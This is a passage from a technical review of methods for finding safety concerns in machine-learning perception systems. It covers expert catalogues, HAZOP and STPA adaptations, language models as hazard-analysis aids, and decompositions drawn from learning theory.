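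The Swedish and Bosch teams asked somewhat different questions, since Borg and colleagues wanted challenges in verification and Willers and colleagues wanted causes of failure. Even so, each team could have found a candidate for its own list by reading the other's. The Swedish list of 2019 had an entry for the difficulty of specifying what a network should learn, and Bosch added its closest equivalent only in 2024. The nine Bosch concerns of 2020 included poor labels, which have no category of their own among the Swedish seven.

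### Consortia and standards committees

A consortium or committee brings in experts from competing companies, who have to agree on a common text. Abrecht and colleagues report that the partners in KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on safe AI for automated driving, used the nine Bosch concerns to structure their safety argument and develop remedies. The project therefore worked mainly on how to address concerns already on a list, so its use of the list is not further evidence that the list was complete.

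Standards committees have formal rules for disagreement. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest group, and it does not require unanimity. ISO/PAS 8800, its 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard and can appear sooner. The document is now due for revision. Engineers already use it, and the safety argument in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), for example, follows it.

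Consensus gives authority to an entry, because several organisations with different interests have accepted it. It probably also favours broad wording, since fewer committee members have a reason to object to a broad entry. Abrecht and colleagues write that the idea of safety concerns had inspired the specification, so any overlap between the specification and the Bosch list is partly due to their shared origin.

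### Language models as additional analysts

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can help experts identify hazards. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's broad training data could help with generally well-known risks that a particular team overlooks. A model would help less with risks too new or too specific to appear in that data. The experiments concern hazards of particular systems, so they are only indirect evidence about catalogues of concerns.

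Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater, such as whether switching the heating on too early could make the water dangerously hot. They judged the answers themselves, without an expert list for comparison, and found that 64% contained something correct and useful and 59% contained something wrong. The model did worse as the system became more complex. 5 of 6 answers about the simplest heater were at least partly useful, but only 25 of 44 about the most complex. The researchers had told the model that no other dangerous events existed. In earlier trials without that sentence, it had suggested some unprompted, such as the water freezing in the tank, and these suggestions are of most interest for making a list.

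Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results with published expert analyses of an automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. The task was to find unsafe commands, such as a brake command that comes too late. After a single brief request, ChatGPT found some that the experts had not listed but missed others that they had. When analysts led it through the method step by step, it found everything on the experts' lists and more. It did best when people examined each answer before asking the next question, but this also took the most time and skill. The published analyses may have been in the model's training data, which would make matching them less impressive.

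A prompt tailored to the analysis method raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with no special wording, but it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general-purpose prompt. Someone who wants a complete list might do better with the general-purpose prompt, even if more of its entries are wrong.

False entries are a serious problem. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models analyse a diagram of an industrial plant using HAZOP, a method in which analysts apply prompts such as "more" or "no" to each part of a system. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid.

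People have to do the sorting. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If the shares found by Lee and colleagues applied to those rows, experts would have to reject between 126 and 162 of them. Liang and Sin could not measure the real share because there are few industrial worksheets to compare against.

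Other results are also mixed. In *FMEA Builder*, Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) found that models could correctly generate over half of the key content of a document listing how a piece of equipment may fail. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. However, the 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* cites work by Xu in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed.

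Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on their industrial cases. Given a scenario, the models almost always identified the right people at risk, but they often left out details that affect the danger, such as a downhill road. They were poor at assigning the car industry's risk classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.261, while a simple set of rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of safety-relevant cases they wrongly classed as needing only ordinary quality management from 14.9% to 41.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them. The models received the scenarios ready-made, so the test doesn't measure how many hazards they would have missed if they had started without them.

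Together, the studies support using a model to suggest candidates for experts to check. Experts will spend some time reviewing false candidates, but they may also find one that fills a gap. However, a model is unlikely to suggest failures that companies never wrote up, because it too learned from what people have written.

### Known biases and their remedies

The order in which people and models work may matter as much as the quality of the model. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how engineers who begin with an AI's draft can let the draft define what counts as a hazard, and spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for others. They can also start to doubt any hazard the AI did not list, and managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes can allow less time for the analysis. Siddique's theoretical model assumes, without measurement, that checking takes 60%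 to 70% of the effort. A team that starts from a published catalogue could presumably have similar problems.

As a remedy, Siddique proposes that each analyst, and the AI if there is one, make a separate list, and that a lead analyst then merge them. Alternatively, people write their list first and then ask the AI what is missing. Separate lists should also reduce the influence of dominant voices, because a junior engineer has written down a concern before a senior colleague speaks. The lead analyst could still discard that concern while merging, so rejected entries are worth recording, along with the reasons for rejecting them.

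Separate drafts help much less if everyone has the same training. Suppose two analysts each find 60% of the concerns. If their omissions are unrelated, together they find 84%, but if they miss the same concerns, they still find only 60%. In the survey by Borg and colleagues, respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency and state-space explosion higher, which is a small hint that background affects judgement. Siddique recommends mixed teams because few people combine knowledge of the technology, the standards, the place of use and the way systems fail in practice. For a perception network, such a team might include safety engineers, someone who manages labelling and someone who maintains cameras.

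An employer's interests can limit what even a mixed team will disclose. Siddique notes that companies usually close their incident databases to outsiders because of liability and intellectual property. An expert may therefore know of a failure but not be free to describe it, or may prefer to list concerns the company can already remedy. Nothing in the Bosch papers suggests that either happened, but a reader could not tell from the finished list.

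Outside review can help with this, provided the reviewers look for omissions. A group with over eight years of experience in automated driving and human–machine interaction reviewed *DriveSafe* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI driving assistants. *DriveSafe* then measured how often six language models refused unsafe requests written from the listed risks. Only the review could have revealed a missing risk, because every request came from the list.

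The influence of recent accidents is harder to guard against, because it can affect insiders and outsiders alike. People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily recall an example. Experts who meet soon after a widely reported crash will probably name its cause at once, and may never get to something as undramatic as a labelling guideline. Listing the cause of the crash does no harm, but the attention it takes may keep another concern off the list. Adding more experts won't help much if they have all read the same news. A fixed set of prompts that takes them through every part of the system would probably help more.

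## Applying guidewords to a model of the system

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts examine a system one part at a time and ask the same questions about every part. The questions come from guidewords, short prompts such as "no", "more" and "reverse" that suggest how something might depart from what its designers intended. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1970s to look for dangers in industrial plants, and it now has an international standard, IEC 61882.

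A HAZOP has five steps:

1. The analysts draw a model of the system, often a diagram of what flows where.
2. They split the model into parts, which they call nodes or locations.
3. They choose parameters that describe each part. For a pipe in a chemical plant, these might be temperature, pressure and flow.
4. They combine every parameter with every guideword.
5. For each combination, they write down what it could mean, what would follow from it and whether that would be dangerous. Many teams also record causes and safeguards.

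*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives two examples. Combining "flow" with "reverse" suggests that the product might run backwards through the pipe, and combining "temperature" with "more" suggests overheating. Other combinations, such as "temperature" with "reverse", may mean nothing, and analysts skip them.

HAZOP is a natural way to seek completeness relative to a model, because the team knows in advance every combination of guideword and model element. Some safety cases apply the same idea through a related method, ontological hazard analysis.

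### A checklist for computer vision

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology applied HAZOP to computer vision to work out which situations a set of test images should contain. There are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, so nobody can test them all. The team instead set out to list the situations that are difficult for vision software, which they called visual hazards, so that testers could include at least one example of each. They preferred HAZOP to other risk analysis methods because it works even when analysts know little about a system at the start, and because the guidewords give them ideas.

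Their model describes vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera. The camera turns it into digital data, from which an algorithm extracts what the user wants to know. Information can be lost or distorted at every stage, and a hazard is anything that causes this. Nearly every problem eventually shows up in the algorithm's output, so the team recorded each hazard where it first arises.

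The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, with 52 in all. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

The team used the seven guidewords that are standard in HAZOP and added ten for space and time.

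| Guideword | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Standard | A surface reflects no light |
| More | Standard | The light has a higher average frequency than expected |
| Less | Standard | The medium is thinner than expected |
| As well as | Standard | Two lights shine on the same object |
| Part of | Standard | One object hides part of another |
| Reverse | Standard | A light source casts a shadow |
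| Other than | Standard | A light source emits a different pattern of light |
| Where else | Space | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| Spatial periodic | Space | A light source projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial aperiodic | Space | An object has a random texture |
| Close / remote | Space | Distant objects look too small |
| In front of / behind | Space | One object hides another completely |
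| Early / late | Time | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Before / after | Time | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Faster / slower | Time | An object moves faster than expected |
| Temporal periodic | Time | A light flickers 50 times a second |
| Temporal aperiodic | Time | A light cuts out at random |

The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords gave the analysts 884 combinations to consider. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in a short summary for *ERCIM News* that the work took nine experts a year. At least three of the paper's authors worked through each location, and the group then compared and discussed the results. A combination counted as meaningful if any one contributor had found a sensible interpretation, so an idea that only one analyst had was less likely to be discarded.

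The finished list had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. Some combinations have none. For instance, "close" makes no sense for the properties of the camera's electronics.

For example, the analysts applied the guideword "no" to an object's texture and took this to mean an object without any texture, such as a plain white wall. The consequence is that the object looks uniform. Whether this matters depends on the task. A stereo vision program estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from two cameras and measuring how far it has shifted between them. Every patch of a plain wall looks the same, so the program cannot find reliable matches or tell how far away the wall is. The entry therefore gives "no reliable correspondences" as the hazard.

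An experienced engineer would probably have thought of the white wall anyway, but other rows are less obvious. Applying "as well as" to the camera's aperture, the analysts wrote that reflections between the lenses can project the aperture's outline onto the image, where the software may mistake it for an object. People brainstorming about dangers on the road could easily miss that.

### The test on stereo vision

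To try out the checklist, six experts judged which of its 947 entries applied to stereo vision in rooms and on roads. They found 289 relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide about the other 106 from the existing test images alone. Some of the 552 did not apply because the team had simplified the task, for example by using only greyscale images and ignoring earlier frames.

The experts then looked for the 289 relevant hazards in three widely used sets of test images. The two Middlebury sets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows roads.

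| Test set | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if the three sets had no hazards in common, they would contain only 167 of the 289 relevant hazards, so at least 122 appear in none of them. Many of the missing hazards involve several light sources or effects of the sensor or the medium, such as fog. A developer could have scored well on all three sets without testing for these hazards.

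The team also checked whether the hazards cause errors. They ran six stereo programs on images in which they had marked the affected areas. A pixel counted as wrong if the program misjudged its shift by more than two pixels. In all 18 pairings of program and test set, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 (about 1.6 on average). Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.

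The KITTI results are the least reliable. Their reference distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner too. It supplied reference values for only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas, compared with over 90% in the Middlebury sets. A later version of the analysis, which Zendel (2023) reprints in the doctoral thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, added a significance test over all three sets. Five of the six programs did significantly worse in the marked areas. The sixth also did worse, but not significantly.

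These results are good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, but they reveal little about missing entries, because the experts marked only hazards that were already on the list. A test for omissions would have to start from the errors, by finding the areas where the programs do worst and checking whether the list has an entry for each. One of the papers in Zendel's thesis mentions a similar idea for future work, looking for hazards in the most difficult images, but warns that the result would depend heavily on how one measures errors.

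### How the checklist grew and shrank

The original team did not consider the list final and invited others to add to it. Murschitz's *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (2018) put the list at about 1,500 potential weaknesses. Zendel gives the exact number of entries in the published version as 1,470, which is 523 (55%) more than in 2015.

This growth shows a limit of counting combinations. The analysts can tick off all 884, but the number of meanings each might have is open-ended. Someone who returns to "texture" and "no" after a few more years of work may think of another problem. A HAZOP therefore guarantees only that someone considered every combination, not that they found every problem.

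The checklist also had to shrink before people could use it. A 2017 conference paper in Zendel's thesis reports that different analysts interpreted the same general entry considerably differently when they applied it to a real task. The researchers therefore agreed on one specific description for each entry. They set aside most hazards that involve time, which left about 750 entries. They then discussed the 350 that could matter for stereo vision and ended up with 117.

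They then searched five groups of test images and found 48 of the 117 hazards. Another 50 appeared in none of the images, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one of the two cameras, and a camera between two parallel mirrors. The remaining 19 are presumably the ones they dropped because of missing reference data, small affected areas or disagreement among the experts.

KITTI contained 14 of the 117 hazards, or 12%. Two years earlier, the figure had been 26%, although the later search covered more KITTI images. By then, the researchers had merged duplicates and become stricter about what counted as an example. A coverage figure like this can help compare two sets of test images against the same list, but it means little on its own.

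Murschitz shows how the team grouped the main hazards for road scenes by their effect on the image when they built WildDash, a set of driving images from around the world. The ten groups include blur, distortion, overexposure, particles such as rain or leaves, and dirt or reflections on the windscreen. The team rated each image for the severity of every group and aimed for more than 15 images per group and severity level. Someone collecting images can work with ten groups, but probably not with 1,470 entries.

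### Triggering conditions rather than safety concerns

Most of the checklist's entries describe circumstances in the scene or the camera, such as glare, fog or a plain wall. These are triggering conditions in the causal chain of ISO 21448, not safety concerns in the catalogues' sense. Zendel explains that "hazard" here mostly means a loss of sensor data quality that reduces the safety of the intended functionality, which is the standard's subject.

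The checklist includes fog, for example, but does not distinguish between the possible underlying reasons a network might overlook a pedestrian in fog. The developers may have had too few foggy training images, the labelling staff may not have been able to see the pedestrians in those images, or the network may be brittle.

The model begins at a light source and ends at an algorithm, which it represents as a processing step that may lose information, for instance through rounding errors. It has no location for training images, labels, the loss function or the people who choose them. None of the four concerns that Abrecht and colleagues list under data preparation has a place in the model, so applying guidewords to it cannot identify them.

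This choice was reasonable in 2015, because the six stereo programs in the test used hand-written rules and had no training data to analyse. The list of more than 900 hazards is complete, at most, relative to a model of how light becomes data, so its length is not evidence that it also covers a trained network.

The two types of list work well together, though. A catalogue includes the concern that training data may not cover the operational design domain, but it doesn't list which conditions to look for in the data. Engineers can get those from a checklist of visual hazards.

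### Putting the learning process into the model

If the model of the system omits the training process, analysts can add it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called HILLS, in which analysts divide a system with a machine-learning component into three levels and run a HAZOP on each. The system level covers users, hardware and the data that pass between components. The life-cycle level covers how people develop and deploy the network. The inner level covers the network itself. Analysts treat each layer as a node if the network has up to five layers, and group layers into blocks by function if it has more.

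The paper's case study is an underwater robot that has to find a dock and steer into it. The robot uses a neural network to detect and locate objects in its camera images. The paper lists 11 nodes, including data collection, labelling and setting hyperparameters (the training settings that developers choose by hand).

The researchers gave some standard guidewords new meanings. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, now means too little data. They also added five guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data). A few rows from the three levels illustrate the results.

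| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission | No action | Erratic path | The sensor briefly delivers no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Life cycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling | Check the labels |
| Life cycle | Data collection | Attacked | Poisoned data | Someone has contaminated the input data | Trace where the data came from |
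| Inner | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Parts of the network stop responding | The learning rate is too high | Choose a suitable rate |

The first row resembles an entry in an ordinary HAZOP. The second is a safety concern found in most of the catalogues. The researchers call such results "latent hazards", because a wrong label cannot damage anything until a robot acts on the network's output. So guidewords can lead to safety concerns if the system model includes the places where those concerns arise.

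It is less clear that the method would have found these concerns if nobody had known about them. The guideword "perturbed" is on the list because the researchers already knew that attackers can manipulate networks, and "wrong" and "label" together more or less describe the problem of wrong labels. The guidewords are useful for reminding analysts to check each node for known types of failure, but this is different from discovering a new type.

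The choice of nodes has the same effect. The 11 nodes in the paper include none for testing the finished network. An analyst who used only these would have no obvious place to record that the test images resemble the training images too closely, or that the performance measure ignores safety. The researchers say that HILLS is meant to cover all potential hazards, but they did not compare its results with an independent list.

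They also want to trace causes from one level to another and suggest starting with guidewords that occur at both levels. They concede that this works only in the ideal case. Choosing guidewords is "arguably a quite subjective activity", and two experts may use different words for the same cause.

### Analysing control instead of parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents happen when a system loses control of something, even if every part works. ChatGPT and the analysts applied this method to the emergency brake in the study from the previous section. In STPA, analysts name the accidents they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback. Then they look for unsafe commands, work out what could cause each one, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

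STPA has four prompts in place of guidewords. For an automatic emergency brake, the analysts would ask what happens in these cases:

- The controller does not brake when it should.
- It brakes when it should not.
- It brakes too early, too late or in the wrong order relative to other actions.
- It releases the brake too soon or holds it too long.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites the method's handbook for the claim that these four types cover every way a command can be unsafe. That is plausible, since it is hard to think of a fifth. But the claim applies only to commands in the diagram, so it does not help if the analysts forgot to draw a controller.

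The same paper surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning, and shows that analysts usually leave out the people who train the network. It classifies 29 of the papers as modelling only the system in operation and two as also modelling its development, and finds none that examines the inside of the network.

The researchers propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment. It treats a developer as a controller, and the choice of a training setting as a command that can be unsafe. The researchers tried it on an emergency brake controlled by a network that learns by trial and error in a simulator, where a reward function scores its actions. An earlier STPA of such brakes had modelled only the sensors, controller and actuators.

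In DeepSTPA, one unsafe command is an incomplete reward function. If the developer penalises collisions but forgets a secondary goal, the trained network may perform poorly and send the wrong signal to the brake. Ordinary STPA can show that the brake fails to act, but it has no loop that leads back to the developer. DeepSTPA also traces the failure into the network, for example to a layer that picks up too little detail because its filters are too large.

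Qi and colleagues rate STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA, with its extra loops, as doing so "comprehensively", but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgements, with no hazard counts to support them and no check by a second team. The researchers find the result unsurprising, because a diagram with more commands yields more unsafe commands. The comparison therefore confirms that a larger model produces a longer list, but it cannot show that the list is comprehensive in any wider sense. Qi and colleagues also note that a fuller list of causes would require experts in this type of learning.

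They also found the four prompts too general for machine learning. The prompts cover every case but may not bring a particular one to mind. Under the second type, a command that causes danger when given, they added the subcategories "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed".

### Who chooses the guidewords

HAZOP is a procedure, but designing it takes personal judgement. Guiochet points out that no systematic method exists for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. The choice of parameters matters even more, because the whole study relies on it.

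Guiochet's own remedy is to take the parameters from standard software diagrams. One application is a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, sit down and walk. The description of "standing up" contains nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient". Combining them with six guidewords gives 54 deviations. Applying "no" to the example condition gives a case where the robot is in the wrong place when the patient tries to stand up, so the patient may fall. Analysts no longer have to invent parameters, but they depend on the person who wrote the nine conditions. Guiochet also acknowledges that analysts may interpret the same guideword differently, and that no single technique finds all hazards.

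Guideword sets vary in recent work. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, to a two-armed robot that supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. It rewrites SHARD's definitions to fit a robot that helps people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for people who make safety decisions about the most advanced AI systems. In one, a person spends 90 minutes going through a system with guidewords, without automated help, to find unrecorded objections.

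| Source | Subject | Guidewords |
|---|---|---|
| Guiochet | Conditions for a robot's tasks | No, other than, as well as, part of, early, late |
| Qi and colleagues (HILLS) | Development and inner workings of a network | Wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed, incapable, plus standard ones |
| Stefanakos and colleagues | Services of a medical robot | Omission, commission, early, late, value |
| *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* | Safety decisions about advanced AI | No, partial, wrong level, deferred, assumed, as-if |

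Some of the differences are only in wording, since "omission" means much the same as "no". Others affect what analysts are likely to notice. Only HILLS has a guideword for an attacker. A team using the mammography set could record manipulated data under "value", but that word wouldn't prompt them to think of an attack. Only the last set has "assumed", which might lead a team to ask whether anybody had checked that the training images match the roads where the car will drive. Choosing guidewords therefore relies on expert judgement, with the same blind spots as an expert's list, but that judgement is made before the analysis begins.

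Using two methods can reduce this dependence. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to find unsafe interactions between patient, staff and robot. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions or a misreading of what the robot was doing, without any component failing. Both methods still depended on the same description of the procedure, which the team had drawn up with clinicians and patient representatives. The team warns that the value of a SHARD analysis also depends on how creatively the analysts think and how closely the finished system follows the design. The second condition could be hard to meet for a network that its developers keep retraining.

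Adding more guidewords and parameters is another option, but it takes time. In the computer vision study, each additional parameter would have meant 17 more combinations for several people to examine. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), teams that develop machine-learning products rarely do even a basic analysis. The paper argues that developers could have anticipated many problems that seem to come as a surprise.

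*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers describe their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks, so that outsiders can judge their claims about risk. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. For judging completeness, the most useful thing to publish would be the model of the system. An outsider will struggle to say what is missing from a list of 1,470 hazards, but may quickly notice that a diagram has no box for the people who label the data.

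## Deriving concerns from learning theory and the development process

In a HAZOP, analysts decide what goes into the diagram and may leave out something important. They could instead start from a division that covers everything by construction. For example, everything that shapes a network's output happens either before training ends or afterward, so analysts who examined both periods in full would miss no cause. That division is too coarse to be useful, but researchers have proposed finer ones based on learning theory, the influences on a perception system, and the stages of development.

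### The gap between measured and actual risk

Willers and colleagues start from the theory of supervised learning. Camera images, X, and correct descriptions of what they show, Y, have a joint probability distribution, p(X, Y), in which some scenes are common and others rare. Nobody knows this distribution, so the network learns an approximation of it from a finite dataset and makes mistakes wherever the approximation is not good enough. Willers and colleagues trace some of their concerns to this approximation, but they don't divide it into parts.

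One way to divide it is to compare error rates. Count 1 for each wrong output and 0 for each right one. The average is the network's risk, and five versions of it matter here:

- F is the risk in the field, judged by correct labels.
- D is the risk across the range of scenes that the development data came from, judged by correct labels.
- L is the risk across the same scenes, judged by labels of the quality that the labelling staff produce.
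- N is the risk on a new test set from these scenes, with the same quality of labels, that nobody has used before.
- T is the risk on the test set that the developers actually used.

Developers know T and want to know F. The difference is:

F − T = (F − D) + (D − L) + (L − N) + (N − T)

This always holds, because D, L and N cancel out. The four brackets measure distribution shift, label error, the effect of a finite sample, and the reuse of test data. The last bracket also includes chance differences between the two test sets. Any of the brackets can be negative, so two large errors can offset each other and leave a small total.

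*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar sum without the term for labels. The researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2% accuracy. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one percentage point of this drop. If the cause had been years of tuning models on the same test images, the later, more heavily tuned models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest images, they could almost exactly reproduce the original scores.

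The sum helped them rule out two explanations, but they needed another experiment to find out what had changed. Many different causes can contribute to the "distribution shift" term.

The finite-sample term is the only one with a simple formula. If a new test set has n independent images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that L and N differ by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Developers need about 38,000 images to keep the chance of a difference greater than one percentage point to at most 1 in 1,000. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses the same inequality to calculate dataset sizes with aircraft certification in mind.

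Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a driving dataset needs more images than the formula gives. A random test set may also contain no rare, dangerous scenes, but Willers and colleagues warn that adding them by hand may make the sample no longer random.

### Concerns with no place in the sum

The table assigns the fourteen concerns of Abrecht and colleagues to the parts of the sum. Some placements are debatable. For instance, brittleness appears in T if the test images contain the relevant disturbances, and in F − D otherwise.

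| Part | What it measures | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| F − D | Distribution shift | Distributional shift over time; insufficient coverage of the ODD; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch |
| D − L | Label error | Insufficient labelling quality |
| L − N | Finite sample | Unknown predictions for rare cases |
| N − T | Reuse of test data | Leakage in the development cycle |
| T | Measured risk | Brittleness; idiosyncrasies of the model-building process |
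| No part | | Limited specifiability of the ODD; incomprehensibility; uncertainty quantification challenges; safety-agnostic performance evaluation; misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |

Five of the fourteen concerns have no place in the sum. Incomprehensibility limits what engineers can find out about the error rates but does not change them. The two concerns about specification arise earlier, because the sum assumes that somebody knows the correct label and has described where the car will drive. Confidence values do not appear because the sum depends only on whether each output is right.

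Safety-agnostic evaluation doesn't fit any of the four terms because all five risks count every mistake equally. Abrecht and colleagues explain that risk in safety engineering is usually exposure multiplied by severity. The distribution already accounts for exposure, but developers have to add severity, either by giving dangerous mistakes more weight or by including more examples of dangerous situations. The four terms then apply to the weighted risk, but the equation holds for any weights, so developers can't use it to detect badly chosen ones.

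Even F does not fully measure what matters to a passenger. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that a system in use handles only a finite number of cases, so the harm it actually does can differ from the long-run average. A rare but deadly mistake may also barely affect F.

### What generalisation bounds add

Learning theory also offers formulas, called bounds, that give an upper limit on how wrong a trained model can be on new data. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* (2022) compared the nine original Bosch concerns with the factors in such bounds.

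The simplest bound assumes that developers choose from a set of |H| possible functions and that the chosen function gets all m training examples right. A function with an error rate above ε would get m independent examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With |H| functions to choose from, the probability that at least one such function passes is at most |H|e^(−εm). If developers accept a probability δ of being misled, they can set this expression equal to δ and solve for the error rate:

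ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

More examples lower the limit and a larger choice of functions raises it. This version gives no useful limit for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters could be any of 2^32,000,000 functions, so with a million training images the formula gives an upper limit of about 22 on its error rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. Condurache also gives a more refined bound, but uses both mainly to identify what matters: the error on the training data, the complexity of the set of functions, the number of examples, and how well the examples represent the problem.

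Condurache then assigns at least one factor to eight of the nine concerns. For example, poor labels distort the training error, and rare events require more examples and more suitable ones. The ninth concern, incomprehensible behaviour, has no factor, and Condurache thinks developers can do little about it. Unsuitable metrics are assigned factors, but the connection seems weak, because a bound applies just as well to a badly chosen measure of error.

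Condurache began with the nine concerns and looked for matching factors, so the comparison could not have revealed a missing concern. Starting from the factors is more promising. For example, someone who asked how developers control the complexity of the functions would soon have come to design choices, which had no entry of their own until Bosch added one in 2024.

But the factors depend on which bound one starts with. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), older results were based on the capacity of a whole set of functions, while researchers have since looked for bounds that depend more directly on the training algorithm and the data. One approach is to measure how sensitive the algorithm is. A list derived from such a bound might include "training is too sensitive to a few examples", which the older formula would be unlikely to suggest.

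### Influences on perception

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) start from a diagram of how a perception component works. They borrow an idea from measurement science, where engineers identify every source of uncertainty in an instrument because they cannot know the true value of what they measure.

Their diagram has two halves. During development, sensors record a selection of situations, people label the recordings, and a training procedure produces a model. In operation, sensors record new situations and the finished model interprets them. The researchers identify seven factors in this diagram that affect how uncertain the result is. The last column of the table matches these factors to the fourteen concerns.

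| Factor | Example | Matching concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | People disagree about what counts as a pedestrian | Limited specifiability of the ODD; misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |
| Coverage of situations in development | The training data have too few scenes of one kind | Insufficient coverage of the ODD; susceptibility to data biases; unknown predictions for rare cases |
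| Situation uncertainty | A parked van hides most of a pedestrian | None of its own |
| Sensor properties | The camera's resolution is too low | None of its own |
| Labelling uncertainty | Labelling staff make accidental mistakes | Insufficient labelling quality |
| Model uncertainty | Nobody is sure what the model has learned | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process; uncertainty quantification challenges; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
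| Operational domain uncertainty | A sensor in the vehicle is out of alignment | Distributional shift over time; domain mismatch |

Unlike the sum of risks, this division has a place for specification and incomprehensibility. Leakage and safety-agnostic evaluation still don't fit. They affect what developers believe about the network, not what it perceives on the road, so a diagram of influences on perception has no obvious place for them.

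The comparison also reveals possible gaps in the catalogue. Abrecht and colleagues mention heavily hidden pedestrians under rare cases and changes of camera under domain mismatch, but neither entry quite covers a camera that is equally inadequate in development and in operation. The network would still miss the pedestrian in that case, even though one could attribute the problem to the camera.

Czarnecki and Salay call their work a first step and do not claim that seven factors are enough. They write that only extensive testing and data collection in the field can uncover situations that nobody could have constructed from existing knowledge. Starting from uncertainty can also lead to other divisions. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, also treat lack of knowledge as a root cause, but take a system-theoretic approach.

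### Stages of development

Evaluation has a clear place if one divides the work by time. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. They list the activities in each stage and the properties that its results should have. The first three look like this:

| Stage | Activities | Desired properties |
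|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collection, preprocessing, augmentation, analysis | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Model learning | Model selection, training, choice of hyperparameters, transfer learning | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | Encoding of requirements, testing, formal verification | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible |

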